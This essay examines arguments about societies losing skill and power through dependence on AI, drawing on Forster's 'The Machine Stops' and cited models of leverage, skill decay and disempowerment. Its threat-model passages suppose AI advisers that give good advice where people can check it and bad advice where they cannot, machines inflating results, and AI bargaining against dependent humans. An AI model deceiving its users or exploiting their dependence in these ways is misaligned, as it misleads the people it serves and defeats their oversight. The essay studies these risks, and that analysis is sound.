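It is simplest to use "stagnation" for the civilization as a whole, including its machines, and to say separately when human understanding has stopped growing. By this definition, an enfeebled society whose machines keep advancing is not technologically stagnant, though it could still be morally stagnant. If "stagnation" also covered a halt in human understanding, enfeeblement would count as stagnation by definition, and the evidence from mathematics would have no bearing on whether one leads to the other.

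But such a society would depend on its machines for progress, just as it does for power. If the machines reached the limit of what they could discover, or started inflating their results, nobody could take over the research. Training new scientists would take a generation and might be hard to justify. In one version of Jones's model, even a planner who cares about everyone can wait too long to reverse a falling population, because the ideas that extra people would produce become tiny compared with the existing stock. A government might likewise see little value in training its first few biology students, who would spend their careers trying to understand what the machines had discovered decades earlier.

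## Which losses each risk argument needs

A government that decides not to train biologists risks leaving its people without medicine if the machines fail. Its people might also follow bad medical advice for decades if nobody can check it. Even if neither happens, some people who would have loved biology will never learn it.

These are separate arguments for worrying about reliance on AI, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another. We can find out which premises an argument needs by removing them one at a time and checking whether the conclusion still follows. The table gives the results for five arguments.

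| Argument | What people fear | What it needs | What it can do without |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breakdown** | The machines fail and nobody can replace them | Society-wide competence loss, dependence, and a failure | Loss of power, stagnation |
| **Lost steering** | Institutions stop serving people | Loss of effective control, and institutions that drift away from what people want | Loss of skill |
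| **Misdirected advice** | People make the decisions but follow bad guidance | Loss of oversight skills, and an adviser with different aims | Loss of formal control, loss of backup skills |
| **Lost potential** | Civilization never becomes what it could have been | Progress that halts or goes in a bad direction | Loss of skill |
| **Worse lives** | People lose something that made their lives good | A loss to individuals | Any loss to society as a whole |

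None of these is yet an argument about existential risk. That takes a further premise, which is that the loss is permanent.

### When the machines stop

*The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909) imagines a breakdown. The Machine's designers left full directions, but each of their successors has mastered only some of them, and nobody alive understands the whole Machine. The first faults are small, such as sighing sounds in the music and mouldy artificial fruit. People complain to the Committee of the Mending Apparatus, then get used to the faults. When beds fail to appear around the world, the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs repair. The people of Sumatra are told to familiarize themselves with the central power station, even though it is in France.

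Anyone who understood the Machine could have repaired it, and its failure would have been a nuisance if people had been able to live without it. Forster includes a group who can live without it, the "Homeless", who live on the surface and survive when the underground cities die. In the final panic, the people underground scream for respirators, which they had once used for trips to the surface. The authorities had abolished respirators because such trips seemed pointless.

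Forster's characters have also lost much of their power. Vashti, Kuno's mother, sometimes asks for euthanasia, and the Machine refuses because deaths may not exceed births. But the breakdown doesn't depend on this loss of power. A Machine that obeyed every order would still have worn out, and ordering it to repair itself wouldn't have helped. Similarly, a grid board may have complete authority over an AI that has stopped running. The breakdown doesn't require progress to stop first either, since a machine can break down while improving itself.

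Forster's story can't show how likely any of this is. Its world has one Machine and real countries have many, so anyone who predicts a breakdown has to explain why the others would fail too. They might, because safeguards that look separate can rely on the same communications or sources of information, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out.

### Institutions that no longer serve people

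Lost steering is mainly about leverage, and Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, has worked out how much of it people would need. The paper asks when people would remain at least as well off as they were before AI. In its model, this happens only if the AI cares enough about them or if they have enough leverage over it. Leverage has two sources. The AI may need something people supply, or people may be able to do it damage if bargaining fails. With an AI that cares nothing about them, people can stay above their old standard of living only if

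*x* < (1 − θ) + γ

Here *x* is the share of all resources that people need to live as well as before. The AI could produce a fraction θ of its full output without people, so it would lose 1 − θ if they stopped cooperating. The damage they could do is γ, also as a fraction of the AI's full output.

Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in people's hands, so that they need only a quarter as much to keep their old standard of living. If the AI would lose 10% of its output without people, and they could do damage worth another 10%, their leverage is 20%, which is less than the quarter they need. If they could do 20% damage, their leverage is 30%, which might be enough. Even then, they could end up below their old standard, because an AI that bargained hard enough would give them little more than they would have if the talks failed.

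The inequality doesn't measure what people know, so their skill counts only if the AI needs it or they can use it to do damage. Mohseni mentions that most horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. The animals could presumably still pull as well as before.

The other premise is that institutions drift. It is needed because people who had lost all control could still get what they wanted from an AI that shared their aims. Mohseni also accepts that an indifferent AI might leave people alone if it could get everything it wanted elsewhere. People would be worse off only if it competed with them for things such as land and energy. The model assumes, but doesn't prove, that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable.

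Incompetence is one way to lose control. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that every crisis takes money and analysts away from long-term work, until an institution can no longer form a view of its own. The paper's argument depends on this loss of competence, which may well happen to some institutions. But a country that kept all its analysts could still lose control if its companies and officials no longer needed anybody's consent.

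### Advice that nobody can check

With misdirected advice, people stay in charge of choosing the treatment or the grid plan, but an adviser with other aims tells them which to choose, and they can't recognize that the advice is bad. An adviser that shared their aims would still make mistakes, but the mistakes would not all push in the same direction. People who had kept their oversight skills would notice the pattern in the bad advice and find another adviser.

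In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the psychologists Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when an AI adviser is consistently wrong. Participants answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser and could change their answers. Some advisers always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. The table shows how often the advisers persuaded people.

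| | Adviser always right | Adviser always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **People saw the correct answer after each conversation** | 67% | 21% |
| **People did not see it** | 38% | 48% |

The questions were hard enough that people in an earlier test got only 47% right, no better than guessing. The participants therefore had little skill for judging the advice. Those who saw the answers learned to distrust the bad adviser within a few conversations, but those who never saw them did not.

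People who lack the skills to oversee an adviser can still partly judge its advice by the results when these are quick and reliable, so misdirected advice is mainly a threat where results come slowly. A clever adviser might also give good advice wherever people can check it and save bad advice for decisions whose results nobody will see for decades.

### Lost potential and worse lives

The lost-potential argument works only if progress stops or goes wrong in one of the ways Bostrom distinguishes. Progress can stop without anybody losing a skill, as when Japan's gunsmiths stopped improving their guns while they were still good at making them. If machines kept making valuable discoveries, people's ignorance would not support the argument.

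*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of progress in a bad direction. The economy grows quickly, but nearly all the growth goes into computing centres that perform calculations no person understands or has any use for. People live no worse than they do today, but the paper still calls this an enormous loss of human potential because they can no longer direct the economy's resources to ends they choose. Here the loss of control causes the loss of potential. Someone who thought the calculations were valuable in themselves would consider the loss smaller.

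The worse-lives argument needs only one person's loss. Vashti, in Forster's "The Machine Stops", knows several thousand people and lectures on music, but she dislikes the stars and can hardly bear to visit her son. Her life would be just as narrow even if the Machine never stopped and half the world could repair it.

Vashti doesn't think her life is narrow, and readers of the story may disagree about whether she is wrong. If a good life is one that satisfies the person living it, hers is fairly good until the end. Rousse would presumably reply that she has lost much of her capacity to care about things, so her satisfaction is poor evidence that her life is good. Measuring her skills would not settle this disagreement. *Who's in Charge?* also accepts that not every handover makes a life worse.

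The worse-lives argument has the easiest premise to establish and the most modest conclusion. Millions of people might each lose something they valued while their society remained safe, free and inventive.

### When is a loss permanent?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki, recognizes three existential outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilization can never recover, and permanent disempowerment. On permanent disempowerment, the paper states, "Delegation alone does not establish this endpoint." People who have handed over their decisions may still have the right to take them back, another system to turn to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why all of these would fail.

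A long loss isn't necessarily permanent, because a society that hasn't recovered after a hundred years might still recover later. A low estimated chance of recovery doesn't show that a loss is permanent either. The Sienickis also point out that a society can recover without restoring its old institutions and technology, as long as people regain what they need for a viable future.

By this standard, the disaster in Forster's story may not be existential, because the Homeless survive when the underground cities die. Kuno says nobody will start the Machine again because humanity has learnt its lesson, but his mother expects some fool to start it again tomorrow. If she is right, people might repeat the same collapse many times, which is one of Bostrom's forms of permanent stagnation.

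Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer a mathematical reason to think that lost skills might never come back. In their model, people's skill *H* runs from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of tasks they delegate to AI. Skill changes at the rate

α(*H* + 0.01)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The first part is learning and the second is forgetting, with α and β setting their speeds. People learn only from tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. The 0.01 represents what they can learn when they start with no skill. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are. In simulations, skill collapses once the AI reaches about 85% of expert ability. Park and colleagues consider recovery from near zero too slow to be practical.

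Their equation implies an easier recovery than that if people take all the work back. Going from no skill to half of full skill then takes only about four times as long as going from a quarter to half. In the model, the greater obstacle is that people who are worse than the AI will start delegating again. The loss lasts because they keep choosing to delegate, and a law or a change in customs could alter that choice.

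The evidence for the model is also limited. Park and colleagues fitted it to school mathematics scores in 15 countries and used the spread of the internet as their measure of delegation, but much else changed in those countries' schools between 2003 and 2022. By their measure, GPT-4 had passed the 85% threshold by March 2023. If they are right, skills should be collapsing in the fields where people delegate most, and researchers could check whether they are.

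In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, Sahoo gives an economic reason why the loss could be permanent. Rebuilding a team of human experts takes years of spending, while an AI already does the job, so an institution that compares the two each year may never choose the people. In Sahoo's simulation, procedures for challenging the AI's decisions delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but don't prevent it. These figures follow from the equations he chose, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it.

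Jedlička's objection that such scenarios leave out resistance weakens the claim that the loss would be permanent more than the claim that it would happen. A gradual loss of power could easily continue for thirty years without a revolt, but a permanent one would have to survive every later war, depression and religious revival, in every country. If even one country kept its skills and its elections, its people could teach the others.

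Permanent loss of power is not sufficient for an existential catastrophe either. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites Bales's argument that many forms of disempowerment could fall well short of one. If people permanently lost the right to set their own electricity prices, they would have less power, but humanity's future would hardly depend on it.

### Would saving skills save power?

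Suppose a society has a 0.5 chance of losing its competence. If it does, it has a 0.4 chance of then losing power. If it doesn't, it still has a 0.2 chance of losing power, for instance because nobody needs its skilled people. Its total chance of losing power is

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3

Even a programme that fully preserved competence would only reduce this risk to 0.2, two-thirds of its original level, because skilled people can lose power too.

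The programme achieves this reduction only if losing competence causes the loss of power. *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* suggests that public reasoning and institutions may have been weak before people came to depend on AI. The essay mentions that the share of American adults with the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, when chatbots were just becoming popular. Weak institutions might cause a society to neglect its skills and, separately, to lose power.

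The next table shows 400 imaginary countries in which this happens. Half of the countries with weak institutions lose power, compared with a tenth of those with strong institutions, whatever happens to their skills.

| | Lose competence | Of these, lose power | Keep competence | Of these, lose power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **200 with weak institutions** | 150 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| **200 with strong institutions** | 50 | 5 | 150 | 15 |
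| **All 400** | 200 | 80 | 200 | 40 |

The bottom row matches the original figures, since 80 of 200 is 0.4 and 40 of 200 is 0.2. But if all 400 countries preserved their competence, 120 would still lose power, the same number as before. A researcher who had only the bottom row might recommend a large and useless training programme, whereas comparing countries with similar institutions would show that skills made no difference. The same figures could also arise if people lost power first and then let their skills decline, as in some sequences that Hendrycks and Mazeika describe.

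Competence might do more to make a loss of power temporary than to prevent it. Go back to the case in which losing competence does cause the loss of power. Suppose also that the loss is permanent half the time in societies without competence, and a tenth of the time in societies that have kept it, since their people can still run things if they switch the machines off. The chance of a permanent loss is then

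0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.11

If the society is certain to keep its competence, the chance of losing power for good falls to 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Preserving skills would cut the chance of losing power at all by a third, and the chance of losing it for good by more than four-fifths. These numbers are all invented to illustrate why someone who worries mainly about existential risk might spend more on skills than someone who worries about losing power for a generation.

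### Which remedy answers which argument

| Remedy | Argument it answers | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| **Practice and backups** | Breakdown | Skilled people can still lose power if nobody needs them |
| **Leverage and rights** | Lost steering | Voters can still follow bad advice |
| **Independent advice** | Misdirected advice | There may still be nobody to take over if the machines fail |
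| **Research diversity** | Lost potential | People may still lose skills they valued |

Practice is the most direct way to prepare for a breakdown. In simulations by Park and colleagues, people who had to do 20% of their tasks without AI kept 92% more skill than they otherwise would have. Regular AI failures also left people with 2.7 times as much skill, because they had to do the work themselves during the outages. A grid company could get a similar benefit by switching off its AI on a planned day each month, when the weather is mild and demand is low. But the company still wouldn't need its engineers on the other days, so this would do little for their bargaining power.

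Leverage is harder to preserve, because only people who control something the AI can't get elsewhere have it. Mohseni shows that if several groups can supply the same thing, they undercut each other until each gets no more than it would have without a deal. A small group that controlled the supply of computer chips could keep its leverage for a long time, but everyone else would depend on that group's goodwill.

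Rights can protect people who have no leverage if somebody enforces them. If the enforcer is an AI, people's safety depends on whether that AI cares about them. Mohseni therefore recommends binding AI to future terms while people can still refuse to let it become independent. *How to Count AIs* suggests that voters could also act now, by keeping AI out of critical sectors or by letting AI-run companies grow only as they build a record of trustworthiness. Voters would need to recognize a misleading record to use these powers well, so rights without oversight skills could leave them open to misdirected advice.

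A remedy for one loss can even make another worse. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, it would stop depending on its citizens' taxes and gain economic leverage over them. A citizen who lives on that income may hesitate to join a protest against the government that pays it.

Measurements suggest that AI advisers are far from independent. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that ten copies of one model had the forecasting power of only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they were right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy alone. Using models from different companies helps only a little. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind answered 568 forecasting questions, and the correlations between their errors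 ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 means that the errors rose and fell together perfectly. By the usual formula for correlated errors, three advisers like these are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) concludes that counting suppliers can overstate how diverse a set of models is. A board that wants an independent second opinion should therefore include some people or methods that don't rely on the same training data. Even excellent advisers might only be able to say that a restart plan is flawed, so the country also needs somebody who can carry out a better one.

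Research diversity means funding several approaches to a problem, including unpopular ones, so that one mistaken idea can't stop a whole field. *How to Count AIs* mentions that governments could require companies to train their models in different ways, to prevent a monoculture of AI goals. That might make research and advice more varied. But a civilization could keep advancing through many different laboratories run by AI while its young people learned no science.

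Nothing in the table fully addresses the worse-lives argument. Practice comes closest, but a country might need only a few hundred people to practise restarting its grid, and their drills don't teach anyone else a skill. People who would value a skill for its own sake have to learn it themselves. Schools could give children time to try music, carpentry or biology before deciding which to leave to machines, even if no employer will ever pay for what they learn.
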